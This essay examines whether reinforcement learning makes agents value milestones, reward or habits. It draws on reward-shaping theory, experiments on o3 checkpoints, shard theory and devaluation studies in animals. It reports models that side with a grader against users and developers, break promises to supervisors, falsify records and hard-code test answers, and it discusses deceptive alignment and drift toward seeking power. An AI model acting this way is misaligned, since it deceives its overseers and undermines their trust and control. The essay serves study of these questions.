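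Their experiment compares three ways of rewarding the same kind of progress in Mountain Car, a standard test problem. A car in a valley receives a reward of −1 for every time step until it reaches a flag on one slope. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to build momentum by first climbing the opposite slope.

- When the researchers rewarded the car directly for its distance from the valley floor, it climbed higher early in training. It later learned to avoid the flag, because reaching the flag ended the run and the rewards with it.
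- When they used that distance as an ordinary potential, the car did not learn to avoid the flag, but the shaping did not help it learn either. The researchers suggest that this is because the car lost reward every time it rolled back down, which it had to do to gain speed.
- When they used the greatest distance reached so far in training, the car found the flag sooner and kept going to it.

In another of their experiments, an outer learning program trained agents to play two-lever gambling machines. One lever paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the agent had ten pulls to work out which was which. To discourage agents from trying both levers too much, the researchers rewarded pulls of whichever lever paid out first. When they added this reward as a plain bonus, agents stuck with the first lever to pay even if it was the bad one. Adding it as a potential sped up training, and the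 agents still learned the best strategy.

Bahrpeyma also describes methods that do not use the potential-based form. One of them, ADOPS, compares the agent's estimates of true and extra reward at every step and corrects the extra reward whenever it would make a worse action look better. It preserved the benefit of exploration bonuses in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where earlier corrections based on potentials did no better than using no bonus. Its guarantee depends on training settling on a stable policy.

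### Ending on the true reward

A simpler option than constructing a potential is to remove the milestone rewards before training ends. Parr gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The owner first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally only for bringing them. If the last stage rewards only the outcome the designer wants, the optimal policy in that stage is optimal for the task, whatever the earlier stages rewarded.

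*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a 2026 guide, suggests gradually reducing a reward for approaching the target as the robot learns the final objective, and measuring success on the final task throughout. It warns that abrupt changes can leave the policy optimized for an intermediate objective. However, *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), which tests a two-stage curriculum of this kind for robots, cites an earlier study that found a three-stage one largely ineffective.

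Potential-based shaping has the advantage that the best policy is correct at every stage. With a curriculum of flat bonuses, the best policy is wrong until the last stage, which then has to undo what the agent learned earlier. The last stage will not do this if every door stays locked.

### What the guarantee omits

The theorem covers which policies are best but not how quickly an agent will find one, or whether it will at all. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by steering exploration away from the useful parts of the environment. Adding the same constant to every potential should make no difference in theory, but Bahrpeyma cites 2025 experiments with neural networks in which it measurably changed how well shaping worked. He also cautions against assuming that Wiewiora's equivalence holds for neural networks,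 since the proof is for learners that store a separate estimate for each action in each state.

Training usually stops before the optimum, and whether the agent overvalues keys at that point depends partly on the algorithm. If an agent learns from the whole return G under the rule (G − b) × ∇ log π, that return includes both the 4.5 for the key and all the later deductions. These cancel, so the potential only shifts the baseline b. For such an agent, the earlier argument that milestones are reinforced because their reward comes sooner does not apply to potential-based rewards. But the cancellation also means that the potential gives the agent little help in finding the treasure.

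An agent that updates its estimates after every step receives the 4.5 immediately and learns about the deductions only later. This speeds up its learning, but it may also make the agent overrate the key for a while. If the designer stops training during that period, the agent may make detours for keys that the optimal policy would skip. The theorem limits the damage, because a policy that is near-optimal with shaping is also near-optimal without it.

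A more serious omission is that the theorem does not cover situations absent from training. If every door in training is locked, an agent that always fetches the key earns the same reward as one that fetches it only when necessary. Both policies are optimal without shaping, so the theorem ensures that both remain optimal with it, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to learn one rather than the other.

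The choice between them depends on the network and the order in which it learns things, and a potential might influence both. For example, a network that estimates future shaped reward has to lower its estimate by 5 when the agent picks up the key, so training strongly pushes it to represent whether the agent is holding one. The theorem cannot show whether this makes the agent more likely to treat keys as ends in new mazes, because it compares the total rewards of policies and does not cover how a network represents its goals.

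The guarantee also assumes that the reward being shaped is the right one and that the extra reward has the required form. In language-model training, the second assumption often holds only approximately. *TACO* (2026), a method for teaching models to use tools, rewards steps according to the change in estimated progress, but describes the theorem as "a soundness argument" rather than a guarantee for the whole system.

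Even a perfect potential guarantees no more than the plain reward does. If the designer sets the potential to zero everywhere, the milestone reward is also zero, so training on the treasure alone is a special case of potential-based shaping. The theorem therefore applies to the agents that were rewarded only for opening chests, and they still kept collecting useless keys. Because this kind of failure can happen without a milestone reward, no property of that reward can rule it out. To prevent it, a designer would have to change something else, such as the mazes the agent trains in.

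## The view that training produces a desire for reward, not for milestones

A designer who wants an agent to ignore useless keys can vary the mazes it trains in, leaving some doors open and some mazes without doors. With enough variety, no single milestone always leads to reward. Some researchers expect an agent trained this way to seek reward itself. In each task, it would work out what the grader (the process that scores its attempts) rewards, and then do that.

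In the earlier example of 100 training tasks, getting money helped the agent earn reward in 80. Working out what the grader rewards helps in all 100, and still helps if the designer changes the rewards halfway through a curriculum. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, expect more reinforcement learning to make models more likely to discover this strategy, because it scores well in many environments.

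Reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. An agent in *Door Key* cannot do this because its observations contain no sign of a grader. Language models are trained on text about reinforcement learning and can often guess what their grader checks, so the view applies mainly to them. In an example Højmark and colleagues selected, a user asked a model for an odd number, but a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model chose to satisfy the grader.

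### A race between two ways of earning reward

An agent can earn high reward without thinking about reward. At the extreme, it could memorize a good action for every situation in training. *Physics of RL*, an online post, uses a toy mathematical model to study when reward-seeking would win anyway. In some attempts at a task, the agent reasons about the grader. In the rest it relies on "local skill", meaning rules of thumb that work in that task but perhaps not in others. If p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, the agent's expected reward is

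p × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − p) × (local skill)

where each skill is the average reward from attempts of that kind. The model assumes the following:

- Reward-seeking is very rare at the start. In the main examples, it also begins with a higher average reward than local skill.
- Each skill improves with use, and both can eventually reach a perfect score.
- What the agent learns in one task can carry over to similar tasks. This applies to both skills and to the habit of thinking about the grader.
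- Getting better at one kind of attempt does not help with the other.

In a single task, reward-seeking competes with the agent's other behaviours for reinforcement. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the training of a language model, a common training method strengthens a behaviour in proportion to its frequency times its average advantage, which is how far its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts. Suppose the agent seeks reward by reasoning about the grader in 1% of its attempts, and these earn 0.6 on average while the rest earn 0.2. The average over all attempts is 0.204, so, ignoring a rescaling of the rewards, the product is 0.01 × 0.396, or about 0.004. If half of the attempts were reward-seeking, the product would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, about 25 times as much.

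Meanwhile, the agent practises its local skill in 99% of attempts. Once local skill earns as much reward as reward-seeking, training no longer favours either, and p stops rising. Reward-seeking therefore wins only if it starts well ahead and local skill improves slowly, or if the agent gets better at reward-seeking so quickly that it overtakes local skill.

Adding tasks can change the result. If the habit of thinking about the grader carries over between tasks and local skills do not, every task strengthens the same habit, while each local skill improves only through practice in its own task. A simplified version shows how much this matters. Let reward-seeking keep a constant advantage g for T rounds of training and then lose it. While p is small, training on N tasks raises it by about kNgp² per round, where k is a learning rate. This means that 1/p falls by about kNg per round. Reward-seeking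 takes over if 1/p gets close to its minimum before the advantage disappears, which requires roughly

N > 1 / (kgT × p₀)

where p₀ is the starting probability. If kgT is 10, a starting probability of 1% requires about 10 tasks, and one of 0.1% requires about 100.

The simulations in *Physics of RL* show the same kind of trade-off. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern also holds when tasks differ in their starting skills and in how much they resemble each other, as long as reward-seeking has an average advantage and carries over between tasks at least as well as local skills. So if the assumptions are right, a developer cannot rule out reward-seeking just because a model almost never shows it before training.

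The assumption about what carries over is the weakest part of the argument. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic and proposes measuring these quantities in small language models. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks, and it isn't reward-seeking. Varied training might therefore mainly produce a good general problem-solver. The same commenter suggested that reward-seeking might not be worth learning if it still depends on local skill. In the maze, for example, an agent that knows the grader rewards the treasure still needs to know how to open the door.

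There is better evidence for the more basic assumption that training strengthens whatever correlates with reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found, across 318 training runs, that a behaviour's starting frequency and reward advantage together predicted its later frequency better than starting frequency alone. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked three internal features of a model as it learned to solve school maths problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward predicted whether it would become stronger or weaker, but the size of the change was harder to predict.

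Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops this into a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. Such measurements could help test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, such as the argument that varied training favours reward-seeking. Whether that argument holds for a particular model would still depend on how often the model tries reward-seeking and how well the behaviour generalises.

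### Reward for an action or for a whole attempt

A desire for reward could take several forms. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses the term "fitness-seekers" for AIs that want to be selected by training, or want something closely tied to selection, such as reward. One kind wants high reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Another cares only about the return on its current action, meaning the discounted rewards that follow that action.

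If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, as is common for language models, these two agents behave identically. With milestone rewards, they can behave differently. Suppose the agent can snatch the key, which earns 0.5 but breaks the key, or take it carefully, which earns 0.4 and lets the agent reach a treasure worth 1 four steps later. An agent that adds up all the rewards in the episode takes the key carefully, for a total of 1.4 instead of 0.5. But if the discount factor γ is 0.5, the careful action has a return of only 0.4 + 0.5⁴ × 1, or about 0.46, so an agent that wants the best return on its current action snatches the key. This agent appears to want keys for their own sake, but it would lose interest in them if it learned that they no longer earned a reward.

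A third kind of fitness-seeker wants to influence how the AI behaves after developers deploy it. It would give up reward in training if that made developers more likely to keep it.

Redwood Research considers all of these plausible because each is a single goal that applies everywhere and needs no extra reasoning. An AI that seeks reward only to serve some distant goal must keep reasoning about why reward is useful, and that reasoning may disappear if training never requires it. But Redwood Research also accepts that a mix of narrower motives, such as liking keys in some mazes and wanting to pass tests in programming tasks, could earn just as much reward. If so, the argument for a single desire for reward depends on training favouring simple, general goals.

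### Two copies of a model with opposite beliefs

A reward-seeker and a model that wants what its developers want behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, using about 4,600 documents for each belief.

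In one pair of copies, the beliefs concerned two equivalent ways of building a list in Python, a compact "comprehension" and a longer loop. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards comprehensions and developers who prefer loops, and the second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. None of the documents showed AI models following either preference, because the copies might then have imitated that behaviour. The researchers also kept the beliefs out of the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them there or realize it was being tested.

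The grader gap is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them and the developers prefer loops) − (rate when the grader rewards loops and the developers prefer comprehensions)

For example, if the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the developers has a negative gap. For some comparisons the researchers used log-odds, which keep the gap from shrinking just because a rate is close to 0 or 100%.

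The documents need to include the opposing preference. An earlier version described only one party's wishes. A model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that an invented European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leaders would support it, and used comprehensions. A model told only about the grader's wishes could likewise infer that users wanted the same thing and be trying to help them.

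To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, each model's gaps favoured the party it had been trained to please. They also tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. Its average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, also covers a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to exploit rewards less thoroughly. Its gap changed much less. These checks make it likely that the measure tracks how much a model cares about the grader, at least when it cares a lot.

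The main experiment used checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. The researchers measured three aspects of programming style across 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, developers and the invented law, although the trend varied in strength between tasks. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the models' preference between them changed little across checkpoints, so the models had not simply become more obedient to any authority they read about.

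In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed the two roles, it broke its promise 9% of the time. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points.

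Without the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. The documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which may explain why the early checkpoint broke fewer promises under both beliefs than without the documents. In a second honesty test, where the model could falsify records to avoid a penalty, the gap was also small early in training and large later.

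### Wanting reward as an end or as a means

Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish an agent that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it for some other purpose, so the milestone view could still be true. An agent might want keys as an end and seek reward only so that training does not change that goal, as in the deceptive alignment that Ngo and colleagues describe. Such an agent would also have a large grader gap if it thought its score affected later training.

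Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that might distinguish an AI that wants only reward on the current episode from one with a longer-term goal. Developers give the AI real control over its own training in an isolated environment and truthfully explain the situation. A reward-seeking AI should set its reward to the maximum, while one with a longer-term goal should hold back, since the developers might decide not to use an AI that maximized its reward. However, the AI may not believe the developers' explanation.

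Models' written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published by OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied the same o3 run. In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also reasoned more about reward and searched more often for a grader, but it rarely managed to exploit its rewards during training. In many of the alignment tests, its rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed similarly high, but its written reasoning did not make clear why it took them. The researchers warn that such reasoning may be hard to classify as terminal or instrumental.

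Implanting beliefs creates further problems. The documents might accidentally make one party more persuasive. In some tasks the models rarely recalled what they had read, which would tend to make the gap look too small. Later checkpoints might also absorb documents more readily, which would make the trend look too strong, but then the gaps between the other parties should probably have grown too.

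The o3 experiment compares less training with more training. It supports the prediction that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking, but it does not test whether variety is the cause, because it does not compare narrow training with varied training. It also does not compare models that received milestone rewards with models that did not.

### When a milestone stops being rewarded

Suppose a designer has always rewarded an agent for collecting keys, then removes that reward and leaves the door open. An agent that wants keys for their own sake should keep fetching them until further training changes its goal, whereas one that wants reward should stop as soon as it learns that keys no longer earn any, even without more training. The experiment on implanted beliefs fits the second pattern, because the documents changed the models' behavior without any reward for the new behavior.

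The plain open-door test cannot distinguish an agent that wants reward from one that wants the treasure, since both may go straight to the treasure. Changing the agent's beliefs about the grader can reveal which one it wants. In the last row of the table, the maze also contains a ball, and the agent has time to reach only one object.

| What the agent believes in an open-door maze | If it wants keys | If it wants reward | If it wants the treasure |
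|---|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards only the treasure | Fetches the key | Goes straight to the treasure | Goes straight to the treasure |
| The grader still rewards keys as well as the treasure | Fetches the key | Fetches the key if the reward is worth the detour | Goes straight to the treasure |
| The grader now rewards only the ball | Fetches the key | Fetches the ball | Goes straight to the treasure |

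An agent that keeps fetching keys after the reward ends may therefore just have an outdated belief that keys are rewarded. After its release, there may be no reward at all. Redwood Research considers it unclear what a reward-seeker would do then, but thinks it may well act as though it were still in training. An agent that did so would keep fetching keys.

The ball can mislead the tester too, if an agent that wants keys chooses it to protect that goal from further training.

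## The view that training produces habits, not terminal goals

The agents compared so far each have one overriding goal: keys, reward or the treasure. Some researchers doubt that training produces agents like that. In their view, a reward only strengthens whatever led up to it. A trained agent is then a collection of tendencies, each active in situations like those where the agent acquired it. An agent that fetches a useless key may just be repeating what it did in similar rooms during training.

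### What a reward does to a network

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argued for this view in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In his example, a person trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press makes the computations that led to the trash being put away more likely to recur. Those computations were about trash and cans, because that is what the agent was dealing with at the time. If the agent later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself and would then become more likely to press it again, but its training has given it no reason to care about that.

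Turner argues that training selects for everything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for getting reward, so this selection does not by itself show that trained agents will want reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that an agent that cares about clearing trash would have a reason not to press its reward button, since pressing it would turn the agent into one that cares about the button. This is close to Bostrom's argument that agents protect their final goals.

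Turner also uses reward shaping to argue that rewards don't define what is good in itself. Designers add a potential-based reward for picking up a key only to speed up learning, not because holding keys is good in itself.

Turner's essay covers agents trained by policy-gradient methods, such as the update rule described earlier. He allows that these agents may have a weaker, secondary desire for reward, and that a broad curriculum might favour thoughts about reward by the same mechanism as in *Physics of RL*. In a note added in 2025, he wrote that he had overlooked that language models have read about reward and so could think about it from the start of reinforcement learning.

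The experiments on OpenAI's o3 count against a strong version of Turner's claim, because changing the model's beliefs about the grader changed its behavior. In a later essay, Turner argues that most "reward hacking" by language models differs from wanting reward for its own sake. The models typically find an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program. That does not explain the o3 results, but his narrower claim could still be right, since o3 may have sought reward only as a means to something else.

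### Many pulls instead of one goal

Turner and Quintin Pope extended the argument into "shard theory". A shard is an influence on decisions, formed by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who finds a friend's smile rewarding. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. With repetition, the person develops a pull towards friendship that is active in some situations but not others.

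A small model shows what this would mean for keys. An agent stands at a fork with a key to the left and the treasure to the right. It has a pull of strength k towards the key and t towards the treasure, and it turns left with probability

1 / (1 + e^(t − k))

In a stone corridor like those in training, k is 2 and t is 1, so the agent goes for the key 73% of the time. In a grassy field, where it has never seen a key, k falls to 0 and the figure drops to 27%. Observers in the two places would draw opposite conclusions about whether the agent prefers keys. On the shard view, both have described the agent correctly, and it has no further, "real" preference.

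A shard can be more than a reflex. The Alignment Forum's *Shard Theory* entry suggests that in large networks some shards may be intelligent enough to negotiate with one another. A key shard could therefore plan a route to a key, but only in settings that activate it. Allowing for such capable shards makes the theory harder to test, because almost any mix of flexible and rigid behaviour fits some set of shards.

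In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compared shard theory with research on human learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make values depend less on the situations where people learned them. For example, someone who decides to give up meat may immediately change what they order in every restaurant.

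### Rats that kept pressing the lever

The podcast AXRP (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, describes shard theory as focusing on the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. If the comparison is sound, experiments on animal learning are also relevant, including those on which the devaluation test is based.

Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also received a second kind of food regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had earned and the other half an aversion to the free food. Finally, they let all the rats press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food.

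Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed the lever less than rats with an aversion to a different food. A later check confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite could not explain the difference. No food arrived during the test, so the rats could not have learned then that pressing led to food they now disliked. They must have remembered which food the lever produced and taken its new value into account, which means that these rats pressed the lever as a means of getting the food.

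Adams (1982) then varied the amount of training, in an experiment described in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* (Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2022). Before the devaluation, one group of rats pressed the lever 100 times and another pressed it 500 times, with a food pellet for each press. After the food became unpleasant, the first group pressed less, while the second pressed as often as rats whose food was still good. The usual explanation is that long practice had linked the sight of the lever directly to pressing, so the value of the food no longer affected how often the rats pressed.

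Watson and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2013 experiment by Kyle Smith and Ann Graybiel, in which a tone signaled to rats which arm of a T-shaped maze held food. After moderate training, rats turned away from an arm whose food had become unpleasant. After extended training, they kept running to it, and they ran faster and looked from side to side less at the junction than before.

Researchers disagree about how reliable the overtraining effect is. Keramati and colleagues (2011) wrote in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* that a long series of studies had replicated it. Watson and colleagues judge it difficult to replicate when food depends on the number of presses, as it did for Adams. In one 2021 attempt, rats responded to devaluation whether they had trained for two sessions or ten. In another experiment, which made food available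 at irregular intervals, rats did not respond to devaluation after two sessions but did after 20, the reverse of Adams's pattern. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats that had just drunk alcohol pressed less for it even after at least 100 sessions.

Results in people are no clearer. De Wit and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, found no effect of extensive training on whether people responded to devaluation. But Watson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people practised keyboard responses for 4,000 trials before the experimenters swapped two of the correct keys. When participants had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, they tended to press the old key. With more time, they could override the habit and press the right key within a second.

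### Why repetition may not be enough

Dickinson proposed in 1985 that the amount of training matters less than whether the animal still experiences a link between its behavior and its reward. A rat that always presses at the same rate never finds out what happens when it presses less. He and two colleagues had already tested a related idea by varying the reward schedule. On one schedule, each press had a fixed chance of producing food, so pressing twice as fast produced about twice as much. On the second, food became available only after some time had passed, so pressing faster produced hardly any more. Only the rats on the second schedule ignored the devaluation.

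Something similar happens to an agent under the policy-gradient rule. If it fetches the key with probability p and otherwise goes straight to the treasure, the average update to its preference for the key is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (return with the key − return without it)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. When a door is already open, an agent that fetches the key 99% of the time therefore learns to skip the detour about 25 times more slowly than one that fetches it half the time, because it rarely tries the alternative. The comparison with rats is loose, but it suggests that open doors would help more early in training, while the agent still varies its behavior.

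Choice seems to have a similar effect in animals. Watson and colleagues report that rats trained on two levers, each delivering a different food, tend to stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. They suggest that having to choose keeps the animal attending to the connection between each action and its outcome.

### Telling a habit from an end

A rat that presses a lever for food it no longer wants looks much like one that has come to value pressing. The devaluation test shows only that the original goal no longer controls the behaviour. Watson and colleagues warn against drawing even that conclusion from a single null result, because the animal may be confused or exploring, or the experiment may have used too few animals to detect a difference.

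Blocking the usual route, as in the earlier maze example, can help distinguish habits from goals. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) describes a professor who heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. When he reaches it, he notices his mistake and walks to another entrance. Habit took him to the closed door, although any open one would have met his goal of getting into the building. People generally pursue a goal by whatever means work, whereas a habit is tied to a specific response.

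Suppose the tester blocks the agent's usual corridor to the key in the open-door maze, leaving only a longer, unfamiliar path. An agent with a habit might give up on the key and go to the treasure, like the professor changing course, rather than keep pushing against the barrier. The tester should also run the maze with the corridor blocked and the door locked. If the agent can't find the longer path even when it needs the key, its failure to find it with the door open is not evidence of what it wants.

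Agents trained in thousands of randomly generated mazes have had plenty of practice steering around walls to reach keys, so getting past one more wall may be part of the habit. A better test would use an obstacle the agent has never had to overcome to reach a key, such as a box that opens with a switch it has used only for other purposes.

Even if the agent searched flexibly for keys, that would not show that it wants them everywhere. Watson and colleagues describe a study in which regular cinema-goers ate stale popcorn in a cinema but not in a meeting room. Most psychologists treat this as a habit triggered by the cinema. Jan De Houwer suggests instead that these people may think popcorn completes a visit to the cinema, even when it is stale. He thus treats eating it as a goal that applies only in the cinema. A tester looking for goals of this kind has to change the surroundings as well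 as the route.

Wood and colleagues warn that with explanations like De Houwer's, a critic can always propose one more hidden goal. For example, a critic could say that the professor still had the goal of using the old door. The new-routes test avoids this problem only if the tester specifies in advance both the suspected goal and the behaviour that would count against it.

### Could habits turn into goals later?

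Richard Ngo accepts much of the shard picture but thinks it may describe only a stage in an agent's development. His *Value systematization* (2023) describes how an agent might come to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about maximizing welfare.

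This process involves two opposing pressures, one towards simplicity and the other towards what Ngo calls conservatism, the tendency to keep existing values. Neural networks already tend to favour simplicity, while training encourages conservatism by changing a network only a little at a time. If the pressure towards simplicity is stronger, an AI that is curious, likes access to tools and stockpiles resources might come to care about gaining power over the world. Similarly, an agent with separate tendencies to seek keys, coins and maps might come to value useful possessions in general, and would then seek them in places where none of the original tendencies had been active.

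Systematization could also reduce a milestone to a means. Ngo imagines a person who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, and starts to lie whenever lying is useful. An agent with pulls towards keys, doors and treasure could similarly settle on finishing mazes and treat the key only as a means to that. Ngo also describes an opposite process, "value concretization", in which a broad goal becomes narrower. If an AI that values resources trains for long enough in an environment where money is the only resource, it may end up valuing only money. So prolonged training on one milestone might narrow a more general goal to that milestone.

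One commenter on Ngo's post asked why a mind would ever agree to replace its values with a simpler rule. If an agent values X, Y and Z for their own sake, discovering a simple rule W that summarizes them gives it no reason to care about W instead. It might use W to save time, but it would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. The commenter added that people systematize their values mostly by doing moral philosophy, which has little in common with the algorithm that trains a network.

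Ngo replied that X, Y and Z are often too vague to check against. For example, many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one but would not push someone onto the tracks, even though they may also believe that using a lever makes no moral difference. These intuitions are inconsistent, and a capable mind would probably try to repair them. Another commenter thought it could repair them by adding exceptions, much as a chess expert's rules become more detailed with experience. The agent's values would then become more complicated rather than simpler.

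The commenter's objection applies only to things an agent already values, not to mere habits. An agent that noticed itself walking to useless keys could treat this as a mistake and stop, as Yudkowsky expected of his AI. Or it could wrongly infer from its behaviour that it values keys. Wood and colleagues think people naturally assume that everything they do serves a goal, because they believe so firmly in their own agency. A language model trained on what people write about themselves might pick up the same assumption, though nobody in this debate has shown that a habit becomes a terminal goal this way.

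There is little direct evidence for systematization. Ngo calls the idea speculative, and in 2023 he knew of no example of an AI reorganizing even its beliefs on a large scale. The closest example he gave was "grokking", in which a network keeps training after its performance on the training data has levelled off and then becomes much better at new examples. He also cautions that morality may be unusual, since people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food.

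The o3 results are at least compatible with Ngo's account, because later versions sided more with the grader on average across many coding tasks. That would be unexpected if training had produced only unrelated programming habits. But the experiment did not track whether a general concern for the grader had replaced narrower motives or grown alongside them. Ngo doubts that such a concern would last, because "high reward" has no clear meaning once training is over. He expects further systematization to favour goals that still make sense when nobody is grading.

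## Whether the human attachment to money supports the argument

Hendrycks and colleagues explain intrinsification with the old example of money, which people first want for what it buys and then, supposedly, for itself. The example supports their argument only if people do come to want money for its own sake, and if whatever causes this in people could also occur in a trained network.

### Association, from Gay to Mill

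In a 1731 essay on the foundations of morality, the English clergyman John Gay observed that misers make having money their ultimate end and give no thought to using it, though nobody is born with this taste. In his account, they first notice that money brings pleasant things. The ideas of money and pleasure then become so closely linked that one calls up the other, and the link survives even when they have forgotten what produced it. Gay was more interested in kindness than in greed, and *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism* (Lustila 2018) explains that he thought people become benevolent by the same process, when they associate their own happiness with that of others.

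Association is the central principle of the physician David Hartley's *Observations on Man* (1749), which also drew on the study of the nerves and brain (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015). In Hartley's theory, sensations that often occur together leave linked traces in the brain, so the pleasures of many different purchases can merge into one pleasure that attaches to money itself. But association can also lead a person away from money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartley thought that as people grow in sympathy, they may change their main pursuit in life, and with it their idea of what is in their own interest.

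In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, so he had to explain why some people desire virtue for itself. He compared virtue to money. Coins are at first no more desirable than shiny pebbles, yet people often want to possess money more than they want to spend it, and this desire can grow while their desire for the things it buys declines. Mill concluded that for such people money has become a part of happiness.

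In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore called Mill's claim that money can become part of happiness a contradiction, because Mill meant pleasure by happiness and coins cannot be part of pleasure. Mill could have answered that the miser wants the pleasure of having coins, but then the coins are still a means. Similarly, an agent that fetches useless keys may do so only for the reward it expects. In principle, one could test the miser's motive by offering him a drug that gives exactly the pleasure of owning gold, in exchange for all his gold. If he wanted only the pleasure, he would have no reason to refuse.

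Gay, Hartley and Mill relied on everyday observation and assumed that misers no longer care what money can do. They also said little about why a learned attachment would last after it stopped being useful.

### Allport's independent motives

The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, just as a tree no longer depends on its seed. One of his examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for it after becoming a wealthy banker. Another is a student who takes a subject because it is compulsory and may become absorbed in it for life.

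Allport's explanation of the mechanism started from a proposal by the psychologist Robert Woodworth. Satisfying a desire such as hunger usually takes several preparatory steps, and at first a person takes them only because of the hunger. Woodworth proposed that, with practice, the person begins to want some of these steps for their own sake, even without the hunger.

Allport also cited experiments on rats. Rats that had learned a task when hungry often went on performing it when they were full. Others kept taking a long, difficult path for a time after they had learned a short one. In a third experiment, the researcher twice put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, which made the rats clean them. A month after the start, a microscope showed no irritation, but the rats still made a great many cleaning movements. All three results could equally be habits, like the lever-pressing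 of overtrained rats. The ear experiment did not show that the rats would go to any trouble for the chance to clean their ears.

Learned responses also tend to fade once they are no longer reinforced. Allport acknowledged that a dog stops salivating at a bell once food stops following it, but he replied that a single accident or battle can leave a person with a lifelong phobia. A phobia may last, however, because the person avoids what they fear and so never learns that it is harmless. That explanation does not apply to a miser, who handles his money constantly.

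William McDougall had also objected that if practice turned means into motives, people should have an enormous desire to walk and get dressed, since they practise these more than almost anything. Allport accepted the point and changed the theory. He wrote that a skill motivates a person in its own right only while they are still acquiring it, which is why toddlers walk for the sake of walking and adults mostly don't. Lasting interests such as science or a craft keep motivating people because nobody ever completes them.

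This revision separates two kinds of milestone that the argument about AI usually treats together. An agent soon masters picking up a key, so by Allport's reasoning the key should become only a means again. Nobody finishes accumulating money or computing power, so those could remain ends. But networks probably don't work this way. Allport thought unfinished tasks create a tension that drives people to complete them, and the standard update rule for reinforcement learning contains nothing similar. Under that rule, mastering a step does not by itself weaken the agent's tendency to take it.

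### Chimpanzees, crows and raccoons

In 1936 John Wolfe published experiments in which chimpanzees earned and spent tokens. According to a 1947 account in the magazine Natural History, the chimpanzees first learned to lift a handle on a machine to get a grape. Wolfe then replaced the grapes with white poker chips, which they could later exchange for one grape each. They worked as readily for chips as for grapes and would lift very heavy weights to get them. When he loaded the machine with brass slugs instead, the chimpanzees did no work.

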